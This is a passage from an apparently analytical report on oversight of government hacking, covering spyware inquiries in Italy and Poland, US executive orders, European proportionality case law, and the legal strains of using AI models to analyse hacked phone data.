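A week later, the Citizen Lab published forensic evidence that somebody had infected the phone of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, with Graphite. Another customer may have done it, or the agencies' logs may have been incomplete. Copasir could not settle this by looking only at the agencies it oversees. Paragon said it had offered the Italian authorities a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and had ended their contracts because they declined. Copasir's report largely cleared the government without establishing who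 had hacked the journalists. Access Now's account goes further than the committee's by blaming Italian authorities.

### Poland opens the files

Poland's inquiry went further but took much longer. The country's anti-corruption bureau bought NSO Group's Pegasus in 2017 under the Law and Justice party, partly with money from a fund for crime victims. The state auditor found the payment irregular in 2018. In late 2021 the Citizen Lab identified Pegasus infections on the phones of government critics, including the lawyer Roman Giertych. The opposition-controlled Senate set up a committee that condemned the hacking in 2023 but could not compel witnesses to appear.

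Law and Justice lost power after the October 2023 election, and Poland's lower house then created an inquiry committee that could summon witnesses. In April 2024 the new prosecutor general told parliament that Polish services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges Law and Justice had chosen, declared the inquiry unconstitutional in September 2024, but the committee continued its work.

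On 1 December 2026, prosecutors said they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. According to *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026), the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, also alleged that a former national prosecutor, Bogdan Święczkowski, had requested the surveillance of Giertych and received weekly reports that included confidential legal matters. Żurek also named Tusk's wife, Tusk's daughter and the deputy prime minister, Radosław Sikorski, as targets.

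No court has yet tested these allegations and charges. The people making them include victims of the hacking and political rivals of the accused. Tusk called the former government an "organized criminal group" and said that NSO had "full access" to what Pegasus collected. NSO did not respond to Starks, but it has long denied having such access. An inspector with a right to examine the vendor's servers could check whether it did. Amnesty International told Starks that governments have to trust the company's assurances, with no independent audit.

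### Companies that hack under government supervision

In August 2026 the United States allowed more organisations to hack on its behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) created a programme in which vetted American companies can break into the systems of foreign criminal groups to secretly collect information or to disrupt and destroy those systems. Each company signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security and may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks the contract.

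Two executive directors, one from each department, supervise the programme. They must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. If an operation needs a court's permission, for instance because it targets an American, the departments must get it first.

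Suppose a company breaks into a server in Romania that it thinks belongs to a fraud gang, then discovers that the server belongs to an American. The company must stop, limit what it keeps and tell the programme's coordination centre, which tells the Justice Department. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell the server's owner or to report to Congress or any other outside body. The directors report each year to the president's homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director, and the first report is due in February 2027.

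Written approval for every operation is a serious control that resembles the first half of the British double lock, but the second half is missing unless the operation needs a court's permission. The memorandum promises "complete oversight and control", but the overseers run the programme and have an interest in its success. The companies also have their own incentives, because they may sign commercial agreements with businesses that supply threat information, and may then propose operations in response.

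In *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026) ask whether the companies will count as government agents bound by the Fourth Amendment, and who will be liable if an approved operation causes harm. The memorandum left much of this to procedures due in October and to a classified annex. Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, also thinks much depends on implementation, including how much risk companies are willing to accept.

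### The White House steps between contractors and Congress

Congress can still investigate such a programme, and if a department refuses to answer, a committee can ask the contractor. Asking contractors became harder on 20 November 2026, when Trump signed the order *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026).

According to *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026), contractors and subcontractors must immediately notify the White House of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, the doctrine that lets a president keep some deliberations confidential. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones, although agencies have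 some discretion over the penalty.

NPR's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) says the order covers tens of thousands of businesses. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan to investigate government contracts. Earlier that week, the White House counsel had told agencies to get approval before their officials agreed to testify. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as protection against "congressional overreach".

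Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege, and a president has a fair interest in receiving candid advice. But a committee trying to learn whom ICE hacked mostly needs contracts, logs and lists of targets, which have little to do with advice to the president. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, argues that companies must choose between an immediate threat to their business and contempt proceedings later. Courts may reject particular privilege claims, but that could take much of a congressional term. Most companies will probably obey the agency, since it can cancel their contracts immediately.

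The order reaches AI companies as well as spyware vendors. It followed a Justice Department opinion of 10 August, which Gibson Dunn's *DOJ’s Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege* (2026) says could extend the president's claim of confidentiality to private companies' communications with the White House. Semafor's *Tech companies mum on Trump executive privilege memo* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Nvidia were among the companies that did not respond when asked about the opinion. A committee investigating how the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models could face the same obstacle as one investigating spyware. There is little reason to expect the agencies to answer instead, since ICE left most of Congress's questions about Paragon unanswered.

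### Does oversight only work after an election?

The Polish case supports the pessimistic view that an oversight body mostly helps a new government punish the previous one. Nine years passed between the purchase of Pegasus and the announcement of nine charges, and prosecutors acted only after the governing party had lost power. Governments rarely investigate themselves vigorously, and the officials who approved an abuse can usually classify the evidence.

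Discovering misconduct does not always depend on an election, though punishing it may. Even in Poland, the state auditor found the payment and outside researchers found the infections while Law and Justice was still in office. The election then opened the files and put different people in charge of prosecutions. Copasir reported within five months under the same government that had used Graphite, and MI5's failures came to light without a change of party.

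Defenders of routine inspection argue that officers who know an inspector may open any file will write better applications and avoid hacks they cannot justify. On this view, the public never hears about the abuses that inspection prevents. This deterrent effect is plausible, but its strength depends on the kind of abuse.

Random inspection is likely to find widespread carelessness but can easily miss a small political scandal. Suppose a country approves 3,000 hacks a year, about as many as Britain, and 30 are improper. An inspector who examines 100 files at random has a 64 per cent chance of opening at least one of the 30. With 300 files, the chance is 96 per cent. But if only three hacks are improper, because a minister wants to read the messages of three political rivals, an inspector who examines 300 files has only a 27 per cent chance of opening one of them.

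Inspectors can improve the odds by always checking cases that involve politicians, journalists or lawyers. This works only if officers record every hack and honestly identify the target. A log that the agency cannot edit, like the one Copasir described, therefore matters as much as the number of inspectors. An overseer should also be able to compare the log with the vendor's records, which might have shown who hacked the Italian journalists.

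IPCO could roughly measure how well routine inspection prevents errors. For each serious error, it could publish whether its inspectors found the error themselves or learned of it from the agency, a complaint or the press. It could also inspect some randomly chosen police units more often and see whether their error rates fell. If inspectors were rarely the first to find a serious error and extra inspections did not lower error rates, the case for routine inspection would look weak.

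### Testing an AI model and inspecting its use

AISI, the British institute that tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network, has the technical skill that most hacking overseers lack. But it has no legal power to demand a model, delay its release or order a company to change it, so it depends on developers' cooperation. It is also part of a government department, which makes it less independent of ministers than IPCO's judges.

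Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and also tests models by agreement with developers. It has some of the expertise of a review body but lacks the legal right to agency records that Congress gave PCLOB. Neither institute handles complaints from people harmed by a government's use of AI or inspects how police or intelligence agencies use a model after buying it.

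Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, require changes and restrict their sale. The two institutes have no power to demand access or restrict sales. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not award compensation to individuals. It is itself an executive body, but it does not run police or intelligence operations, so it has less reason than the NSA or ICE to excuse a tool it wants to use.

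The AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it has no such blanket exemption for police work. If a European intelligence agency used a commercial model to break into phones, the Commission could test the company's public model but could not use the Act to demand the agency's private version, its instructions to the model or its logs.

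A state that hacks with AI needs both AI evaluators, who examine the model, and hacking overseers, who examine its use. A model that behaves well in a laboratory may still be used in an unlawful operation, or stray outside its target when used under a lawful warrant. In Britain, IPCO could use its legal access to bring AISI's testers into an agency, where they could rerun an operation from its logs and check whether the model stayed within the warrant.

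If it did this, AISI might learn less from developers, because it would be helping to police their government customers. IPCO could reduce that risk by hiring its own testers, but its budget is shrinking and it would have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

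## Proportionality and its assumption of a human reader

A British commissioner who reviews a hacking warrant has to decide whether the intrusion is proportionate, that is, whether it is worth the harm it does to people's rights. European courts apply the same test to the laws that permit hacking. American courts mostly ask whether a search was "reasonable" under the Fourth Amendment, a less systematic test that involves some of the same considerations.

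### The four steps, applied to one phone

The usual version of the test has four steps, which German judges followed in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), a ruling on police software. The detectives in the earlier example, who want to hack the phone of a man they suspect of importing cocaine, would have to satisfy each one:

1. Legitimate aim: the detectives need a purpose that the law accepts. Catching a drug importer qualifies, but helping a minister find out what the man tells journalists does not.
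2. Suitability: the hack must be capable of helping. If the man arranges shipments on a second handset, his family phone may contain nothing useful.
3. Necessity: no less intrusive method would work equally well. If call records and a search of his warehouse would prove the case, the detectives should use those.
4. Balance, or "proportionality in the strict sense": the benefit must justify the harm.

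A hack can pass the first three steps and still fail the last. If the man only sells a few grams to friends, his encrypted messages may be the only evidence against him. The hack would then be suitable and necessary, but copying ten years of his family's messages would be far too great an intrusion for a minor conviction.

Lawyers use "necessity" in two ways, which causes some confusion. British law lists necessity and proportionality as separate requirements. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence, permits interference that is "necessary in a democratic society", and judges treat proportionality as part of that test.

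Relevance is a much weaker requirement than necessity or proportionality. A text in which the man's wife worries about their debts is relevant because it suggests a motive. But the detectives don't need it if bank records show the same debts, and reading the couple's whole correspondence to find it could be disproportionate. Almost everything on a phone is relevant to something, so a rule that lets officers read whatever is relevant hardly limits them.

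Reading the wife's text is also collateral intrusion, meaning intrusion into the privacy of people who are not the target. Roughly half the messages on a typical phone come from other people, who may include the target's doctor and his daughter's friends. Officers are supposed to estimate this harm before the hack and limit it afterwards.

### Rules written for someone who reads

Several of the safeguards that limit the harm take effect when a person reads something, or decides not to.

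When a state collects data in bulk, computers copy and search a large volume of messages, and rules on "selection for examination" restrict which ones an analyst may then open. The British government relied on this restriction in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a European Court of Human Rights case about GCHQ's interception of internet cables. It argued that no analyst could view a communication until an automated process had sifted the material and somebody had selected that item.

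Minimisation works in a similar way on an American wiretap, limiting how much of a suspect's private life an agent hears. The agent listens to the start of a call, stops if the suspect is discussing a school play, and checks back a little later in case the conversation has turned to drugs.

Investigators should not see some messages to lawyers and journalists at all, so a separate team can read the material first and pass on only what the investigators may have. In *Černý and Others v. the Czech Republic* (December 2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which police had seized a suspect's smartphone and tablet, and a court had ordered a forensic examination of all the data, including deleted files. According to *Advocacy privilege also applies to the client's device* (2025), an account by Ukraine's national bar association (UNBA), the European Court concluded that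 the protection for lawyers' correspondence would be meaningless if it did not cover messages stored on the client's own device. The reasoning applies equally well to a hacked phone.

Germany also protects a "core area" of private life, which includes intimate conversations between partners. Officers listening to a bugged home must stop when such a conversation begins. Software that copies a whole phone at once collects private material before anyone can stop it, so German judges have required an independent body to review the data before investigators use it.

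All these rules control what a person pays attention to. They fit less well when a program goes through every message, because the program can recognise a love letter or a lawyer's advice only by processing it. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023), from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London, therefore treats human inspection as one of six factors in judging automated analysis.

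### Staff time as an unwritten safeguard

A detective with 100,000 messages to read will skip most of them. The detective's lack of time protects private details about other people, such as the divorce of the suspect's sister, even if no law does. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers had been practical. Police had tracked Antoine Jones's car by GPS for 28 days. Five justices thought this violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they gave no clear rule for other cases.

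*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) proposes a rule based on cost. It estimates the hourly cost of the methods used in the Supreme Court's main tracking cases. Secretly following a car with five other cars cost about $275 an hour. A GPS tracker cost about $10 an hour if police used it for one day, and 36 cents an hour over 28 days. A radio beeper of the kind the court had allowed in 1983 still needed officers nearby, so it cut the five-car cost by only a little more than half. Under the resulting test, explained in *The Cost of Surveillance* (Soltani, 2014), a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper than the old one.

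The tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and cost is a poor measure of how much police learn about any one person. A hidden camera in a bedroom is very intrusive whatever it costs. But cost limits how many people the police can watch, and judges tend to miss this because they apply the proportionality test to one case at a time.

The gap is much larger for reading messages. The figures below are illustrative and use assumed speeds and prices. Each message has 15 words, and an officer takes ten seconds to open it, understand it and note anything useful. With names and dates added, the whole set comes to about four million tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for.

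| | Officer | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $50 an hour | $5 per million tokens |
| Assumed speed | 10 seconds per message | 100,000 tokens a minute |
| Time for 100,000 messages | 278 hours, or about seven working weeks | 40 minutes |
| Cost | About $13,900 | About $20 |

The model is roughly 700 times cheaper on these assumptions. Even if it cost ten times as much, it would be about 70 times cheaper, well past Bankston and Soltani's threshold.

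British commissioners approved 3,028 targeted hacking warrants in 2024. If each had produced one phone with 100,000 messages, reading all the messages would have taken more than 500 full-time staff. An agency could never have done that with human readers, but the model could do it for about $60,000, so the agency would have no financial reason to leave any phone unread.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because officers already use keyword searches, rarely read everything on a phone, and would have to check what the model found. But a keyword search helps only an officer who knows which words to look for. An officer can ask a model which of the suspect's friends seem short of money, even if none of them used those words.

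Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, has raised the same concern about scale, warning that AI could let investigations cover "far more individuals than was ever previously possible" (Computer Weekly, *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, 2025).

### The dispute over when intrusion happens

If software reads the sister's messages and no officer ever does, it is not obvious that anyone has intruded on her. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2005 that machine collection and processing cannot in themselves invade privacy, because a computer is not sentient. He thought sifting by computer protects people, since it keeps intelligence officers from reading most of what an agency collects.

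The British government took a milder position in *Big Brother Watch*. It accepted that collecting a message interfered with privacy, but only to "the most minimal degree" if the message sat for a few days in an "amorphous soup" of data and no analyst examined it. It argued that meaningful interference began when somebody selected the message for examination.

The applicants, who included journalists and civil liberties groups, replied that the data were more like a well-indexed library. They said that interception, storage, automated processing and examination were each a separate interference. They agreed that examination by a person was a substantial interference, but argued that advances in machine learning could make storage and processing highly intrusive even if nobody viewed the messages.

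The two sides disagree partly about what privacy is for. If the harm is the embarrassment of having a stranger read your messages, a machine scan that no person reviews does little damage. But people also want privacy because it limits what the state can do with information about them. An officer can put someone on a watch list because of a computer's risk score without reading anything that person wrote.

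Posner's argument works best for a simple filter. Suppose software searches the cocaine suspect's phone for one shipping reference, gives the detectives ten messages and deletes the rest. The sister is better off than if an officer had read everything. But a summary of the phone's contents can reveal to the detectives that she is getting divorced and has money troubles. They would then know her secrets without opening a message, so it makes little sense to say that no human has looked.

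Deletion also matters, because an officer with a new question can later go back to messages that software has scanned and kept. The government's argument was therefore stronger for traffic that GCHQ discarded almost immediately than for anything it stored.

### Strasbourg: an intrusion that grows

In May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, described bulk interception as a gradual process with four stages. Agencies first intercept and store communications, then apply search terms, then have analysts examine the results, and finally keep, use or share the intelligence.

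The judges held that Article 8 applies at every stage, including before a person looks at the data, and even if stored data is in coded form that only a computer can make intelligible. But they also held that intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them "does not constitute a particularly significant interference", and that the interference increases as the process continues.

The court then found that the British system, which Parliament had since replaced, violated Article 8, partly because no body independent of the government had authorised the warrants.

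This compromise is hard to apply to modern AI. The judges assumed that a mostly automated search comes first and an analyst examines the content afterwards. A language model can do both at once, by reading every message and writing a report on it. According to the judgment, safeguards matter most in the late stages, when an agency analyses what it has on one individual or an analyst examines the content. A model's report could count as analysis of an individual even if no analyst reads the original messages. The court did not have to decide whether it does, because the case did not involve such a system.

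*Not So Grand* (2021), a critical commentary from the University of London's Information Law and Policy Centre, notes that the Grand Chamber also departed from an earlier finding in the case, by a smaller panel of the court, that access to data was "a separate and further interference". This matters because a government has to justify each separate interference. If analysis is only a later stage of one process, the government may be able to rely mainly on its original reasons for collecting the data.

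### Germany: analysis as an intrusion of its own

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took the stricter view in February 2023. The case began with Gotham, software that the state of Hesse bought from the American company Palantir in 2017 and ran as hessenDATA. It linked three police databases and could also draw on phone records and data extracted from seized phones. In 2018 Hesse passed a law to authorise it, and Hamburg followed with a similar law that its police never used. By the time of the court hearing in December 2022, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them to prevent future crimes.

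Both laws passed the first three steps of the proportionality test. Preventing serious crime was a legitimate purpose. Hesse argued that its disconnected databases hid important leads, a problem that had become evident during a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU. The judges accepted that automated analysis was suitable and necessary, because no less intrusive method could produce the intelligence equally well. The laws failed the final step, balancing, because they let police process almost unlimited data by almost any method, without requiring even an identifiable danger.

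The judges counted two intrusions when weighing the harm. The first was the original collection, so data from a hacked device carried more weight than a routine crime report. The second was the analysis, which could do more harm than the collection. Linking harmless records can reveal new information about someone's movements, habits and relationships, and can lead police to suspect innocent people.

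The court also addressed the assumption of a human reader. German law has long relied on purpose limitation, the rule that police may generally reuse data only for the purpose that justified collecting it, unless another law permits a new one. The judges observed that courts had developed this principle when people did most of the reviewing and linking of data, and "the practical limits on the amount of work that could be done" restricted what police could learn. Hesse had bought the software to overcome those limits. The court considered this aim legitimate but held that purpose limitation alone might no longer protect people enough.

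However, the judges considered some kinds of automation more intrusive than others. They regarded a software comparison of records as less serious if it took seconds and people who did not match heard nothing more from the police. Posner's argument is sound on this point. The judges regarded open-ended searches for statistical patterns as more serious, and machine assessments of how dangerous a person is as particularly serious. Police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards.

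Even the most lenient standard depends on a comparison with human work. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its ruling, explains that purpose limitation may be enough if the law restricts the software to insights that police could "realistically" have obtained by slower manual work. For one phone, a police force might argue that an officer could have read the messages in seven weeks. It could hardly argue this about 3,000 phones, since it never had 500 people to read them. Limited staffing, which has been an unwritten safeguard, becomes part of the law if judges consider it when deciding what was realistic, but the safeguard is lost if they look only at the individual phone.

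The court protected data from hacked devices more strongly than most other data. Police may normally use lawfully collected information as a lead in a new investigation, but for material from a remote search there must also be an acute or at least sufficiently identifiable danger in the individual case. The court voided the relevant part of Hamburg's law and let Hesse's continue until September 2023 at the latest, provided that police kept material from remote searches out of the precautionary analysis.

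Unlimited analysis was not yet technically possible, but this did not save the Hamburg and Hesse laws, because the judges assessed what the laws permitted, including the use of future tools. That is a sensible approach to AI, because a law may stay in force for a decade while the software changes every few months.

### New laws and new complaints

The ruling set out how legislators could make automated analysis lawful. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, September 2026) describes the wave of federal and state laws that followed, two of which already face constitutional complaints. Bäuerle places the 2023 decision in a series of nearly three dozen in which the court required improvements to police and intelligence powers over information without forbidding the powers altogether.

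One complaint concerns Hesse's revised law. Three members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, sent the court an expert statement in March 2026. The statement, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), discusses problems including vague wording that leaves the choice of methods open and the difficulty of auditing the system.

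German scholars now argue mostly about how early the intrusion starts and how tightly the law must limit it. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, treat it as settled that analysis is itself a substantial interference. They find it hard to understand why legislators do so little to restrict the data that police feed into the system, which is the simplest way to reduce that interference.

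Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, places the intrusion even earlier, when police merge records on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into one permanent pool before running any analysis. Botta considers this a serious interference and argues that the laws allowing it are unconstitutional because they set no time limits for storage and no threshold for what goes in. On this view, a witness to a burglary has grounds for complaint as soon as the police add her statement to the pool, even if nobody ever searches for her name.

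The federal government wants to give similar powers to its criminal police and border police. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) argues that automated analysis needs limits based on human rights because the old limits of human capacity are becoming obsolete. Rohrbach thinks the drafts do not stop officers who are looking for a needle in a haystack from searching the whole hayloft.

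The debate has focused on the police, although intelligence agencies have also been expanding their automated analysis for more than a decade. The Berlin think tank interface found that German legislators had set no specific rules for how the agencies use it.

### What the British public thinks

*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) used a survey and a citizens' panel, and found that people did not consider automated processing inherently less intrusive than processing by humans. Governments that regard machine processing as a minor intrusion may therefore be wrong to expect the public to agree.

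Savanta conducted the survey for its *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025) online between 31 October and 25 November 2024. The main sample was 3,035 adults, weighted to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and occupation. Savanta questioned another 519 people aged 18 to 24 to get a better picture of young adults, and a separate panel of 33 people discussed the issues in more depth.

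Respondents generally supported data processing by national security agencies, even of sensitive material such as identifiable medical records. Support was significantly lower among young and vulnerable adults, and for uses outside the agencies' operations. Respondents opposed letting agencies share personal data with political parties or companies. They cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about intrusion, and considered strong oversight a top priority.

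Computer Weekly reported that 61 per cent of the same respondents said they understood the agencies' work "slightly" or "not at all", while 7 per cent said they understood it "a lot". Their answers may change as they learn more about what the software does. The survey still weakens the claim that ordinary people feel reassured when a machine reads their messages instead of an officer, though it cannot determine when an intrusion legally begins. Oswald, who co-wrote the study, said that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if the analysis is automated and nobody sees the data, according to Computer Weekly.

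## How AI analysis of hacked data strains the rules

Police used AI on hacked messages well before today's language models existed. In April 2020, French investigators began collecting live messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, and sharing them with Dutch police. Dutch officers wanted to find planned murders and kidnappings among what became at least 25 million messages. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), a government laboratory, gave them a deep learning model to do this, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life*.

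The institute trained the model first on web pages and newspaper articles, then on messages between suspected criminals. Staff listed words that might signal violence, such as "sleep" and "dolls", and police officers labelled sentences containing them as threatening or harmless. After training on tens of thousands of these sentences, the model could score a new message from zero to one, with a higher score meaning the message was more likely to be a threat. An officer then decided whether to act.

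By July, Dutch investigators had warned 22 people that they were in danger. Britain's National Crime Agency, which used keyword searches and its own software instead of the Dutch model, said it had prevented 200 threats to life. The agencies were watching different users and may have counted differently, so these figures don't show whether the model worked better than keywords.

### Hacked data and seized data

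Much of the other public evidence concerns seized devices. Searching a seized phone can be technically similar to hacking, because police may still need to break into it. EXFILES, a European research project, helped investigators get into hundreds of phones, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European project EXFILES hacks the latest cryptophones* (2023). Seizure differs from hacking more in law than in technique, since the owner of a seized phone usually knows that the police have it.

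| Tool | Source of the data | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch threat model | Hacked EncroChat phones | Score messages for threats to life | Police used it in 2020 |
| Seven Europol models | Hacked EncroChat phones | Reduce the number of messages analysts had to check | Never deployed |
| Hansken (Netherlands) | Seized devices, and some hacked data | Sort and index messages, photos and files | In use since 2015 |
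| hessenDATA (Germany) | Police databases and data from seized phones | Link records | About 14,000 cases a year by 2022 |
| Europol's Machine Learning Toolbox | Large datasets, including seized devices | Help analysts sort data | New models under review in 2025 |

Hansken is a search engine that the NFI built for criminal investigations. It breaks the contents of a device into separate items, then sorts and indexes them. The Dutch government's public list of algorithms classes it as a high-risk AI system. According to the entry, Algorithm Register's *Hansken*, investigators now have too much data to search by hand. Van Beek (2023), in a presentation on the system, counted more than 2,000 cases, some with over 1,000 seized devices. Hansken can process a terabyte in about 30 minutes, which used to take 10 to 12 hours, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice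 Atlas* (2026).

Hansken's register entry describes only seized material. But the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Launch of new Hansken facility* (2023) announced that defence lawyers could use it to view EncroChat messages, so Hansken also handles hacked data.

Europol, the EU's police agency, passed hacked messages between national forces during the operations against EncroChat and two similar networks, Sky ECC and Anom. It also kept copies for its own analysts. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* reports that Europol planned to run seven machine-learning models over the whole EncroChat dataset, but paused the work when the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU bodies, began a review. Europol never used those models in an investigation. In 2025 it consulted the EDPS about new models for large datasets that include data from seized devices, according to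 the watchdog's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell how far agencies have gone beyond these cases. Dutch police and prosecutors did not reply when Computer Weekly asked whether they had used the threat model, or an earlier version for drug messages, in other investigations, including Sky ECC. Europol has refused to release its impact assessments. Eurojust, which coordinates prosecutors across the EU, has consulted the EDPS on automated translation for its database of war crimes evidence, but the EDPS does not say in its account whether any of that evidence came from hacked phones.

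None of the accounts of EncroChat describes a language model that reads a whole phone and writes a report on its owner, but forensic specialists are at least discussing such tools. In March 2026 a senior researcher at the Netherlands Forensic Institute gave a talk on AI agents as partners in investigations (Henseler, 2026, *E-Discovery met agents*).

Suppose detectives give such a model the data from the hacked phone of a man they suspect of importing cocaine. The phone holds 100,000 messages and 400 contacts, and he uses it to talk to his lawyer and his doctor.

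### Limits on scope

The warrant allows the detectives to look for evidence of cocaine imports between January and June. Ordinary software can enforce the dates by removing everything outside that period before the model starts, but it can't filter by subject this way, because nobody knows whether a message concerns cocaine until a person or a program has read it. The model would therefore read all the messages that a busy detective would skip, including the suspect's arguments with his brother about who should look after their mother.

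The most relevant European ruling is *CG v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Austrian police investigating drug trafficking had seized a phone and tried to unlock it without success, under rules that generally let them do so without asking a judge. The court had to decide whether EU data protection law applied even though the police had obtained no data. Ireland, France and Norway argued that it did not. The court held that "processing" covers any operation on personal data, automated or not, and that the police had begun processing when they tried to unlock the phone.

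If a failed attempt counts, a model that reads the suspect's messages must count too, even if no officer sees them. For European police, this resolves part of the dispute over when an intrusion begins. The directive does not bind intelligence agencies in the same way, because it excludes activities outside EU law, which generally include national security.

Police access to data on a mobile phone is not necessarily limited to serious crime, according to the CJEU's *Access by the police to data contained in a mobile telephone* (2024). The judges thought such a limit would let too many other offences go unpunished. Instead, they required legislation to define the relevant offences precisely and police to act proportionately. A court or independent body must also approve access beforehand, except in justified emergencies, and must be able to refuse or restrict it.

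A judge could use that power to restrict what detectives ask the model. Asking "Which messages arrange a delivery?" stays within the warrant, but asking "What crimes has this man committed?" turns the search into a general one. The model may read the same messages to answer either question, so a warrant that lists only files and dates would not distinguish between them.

### Privileged and intimate messages

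Detectives can filter out messages to and from the lawyer's number if they know it. But the suspect has forwarded some of the legal advice to his brother, and software can find those copies only by processing them.

Suppose a hacked phone contains about 100,000 messages, 500 of them privileged, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the privileged ones, so that detectives see the other 25. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the non-privileged messages, it hides about 1,000 of them, which might include evidence for either side. If each of Britain's 3,028 targeted hacking warrants in 2024 had produced one such phone, the filter would have let through about 76,000 privileged messages.

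A human filter team also makes mistakes, and someone on the team has to read the private material, so a machine could be an improvement even with this error rate. But the filter has to run before the detectives' own model processes the phone's data. Otherwise they could ask that model how the suspect is likely to defend himself, and it could paraphrase the lawyer's advice without showing them any privileged messages.

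Blocking the suspect's messages with his doctor does not hide his illness. He has told his brother about missed work and complained to a friend about side effects, and a model can infer the illness from these remarks. In Landeck, the CJEU held that the special protection for sensitive data also covers information revealed indirectly, through "deduction or cross-referencing". Police may process such data only where strictly necessary, and the court expects this to be so in only a limited number of cases.

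A model that infers the diagnosis has therefore produced protected data that might not appear in any message. Filtering the model's input won't reliably prevent this, so the detectives also need to filter its output.

### Old data and new offences

Two years later, tax investigators want to know whether any of the suspect's contacts paid their staff in cash. Officers would need a good reason to spend weeks rereading the phone's contents, but they could use a model to find out within an hour.

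In *The future of data-driven investigations in light of the Sky ECC operation*, Oerlemans and Royer (2023) use the term "data-driven criminal investigations" for this kind of reuse, in which police enrich data from an earlier phase and link it with other data for future cases. They give EncroChat as one example.

Under Landeck, police must define their purpose by the time they first try to get into a phone. This helps only if the purpose is narrow. A purpose such as "importing cocaine in 2026" would exclude the tax question, but "organised crime" might not.

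Accidental discoveries are harder to control. A detective reading messages about cocaine may notice that one contact sells untaxed cigarettes. Rules that let police act on such discoveries do limited damage when a detective makes only a few. A model told to report anything suspicious would make far more, and detectives could call all of them accidental.

In Germany, police need at least an identifiable danger before they reuse data from a hacked device. AI analysis strains this rule less, because reducing the effort of searching does not make that condition easier to meet.

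### Deletion after training

If a jury acquits the suspect and the police have to delete his data, an inspector can check whether they have erased their copy of the phone. But the model's summary may remain in another case file, and a search index may still contain the names of his contacts. The police could deal with this by tagging every summary and index entry with the phone it came from, but that gets harder once a model has combined data from several phones in one report.

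Training a model on the suspect's messages creates a worse problem, because deleting the messages does not remove their effect on the model, and models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data. The Dutch threat model was trained on messages between suspected criminals, and Europol planned to train its seven models on EncroChat data.

Engineers could retrain the model without the suspect's messages, but they are unlikely to want to do that after every acquittal. "Machine unlearning" aims to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch. The watchdog listed it among six AI trends in 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), a resolution on the watchdog's budget.

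The simplest rule would be to ban training on hacked messages. But a model trained without examples of how criminals write may miss messages in which "sleep" means murder. If legislators allow such training, they should at least require the agency to show beforehand how it would remove one person's data.

### The other 400 people

Suppose a suspect's phone holds 400 contacts, one of whom is his daughter's piano teacher. A detective might glance at her messages about lesson times and move on. A model could write a page about her income, her movements and who else she knows, and do the same for the other 399 contacts. If each of the 3,028 British warrants produced a phone like this, that would make about 1.2 million profiles, although many people would appear more than once.

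Profiles built from hacked data become more revealing when police link them. CETaS recommends that agencies monitor the cumulative intrusion from automated systems that feed into each other over a long period. Suppose a piano teacher appears in three suspects' phones because they live in the same neighbourhood. Software that looks for connections might treat her as a link between them, and police might then examine her bank records.

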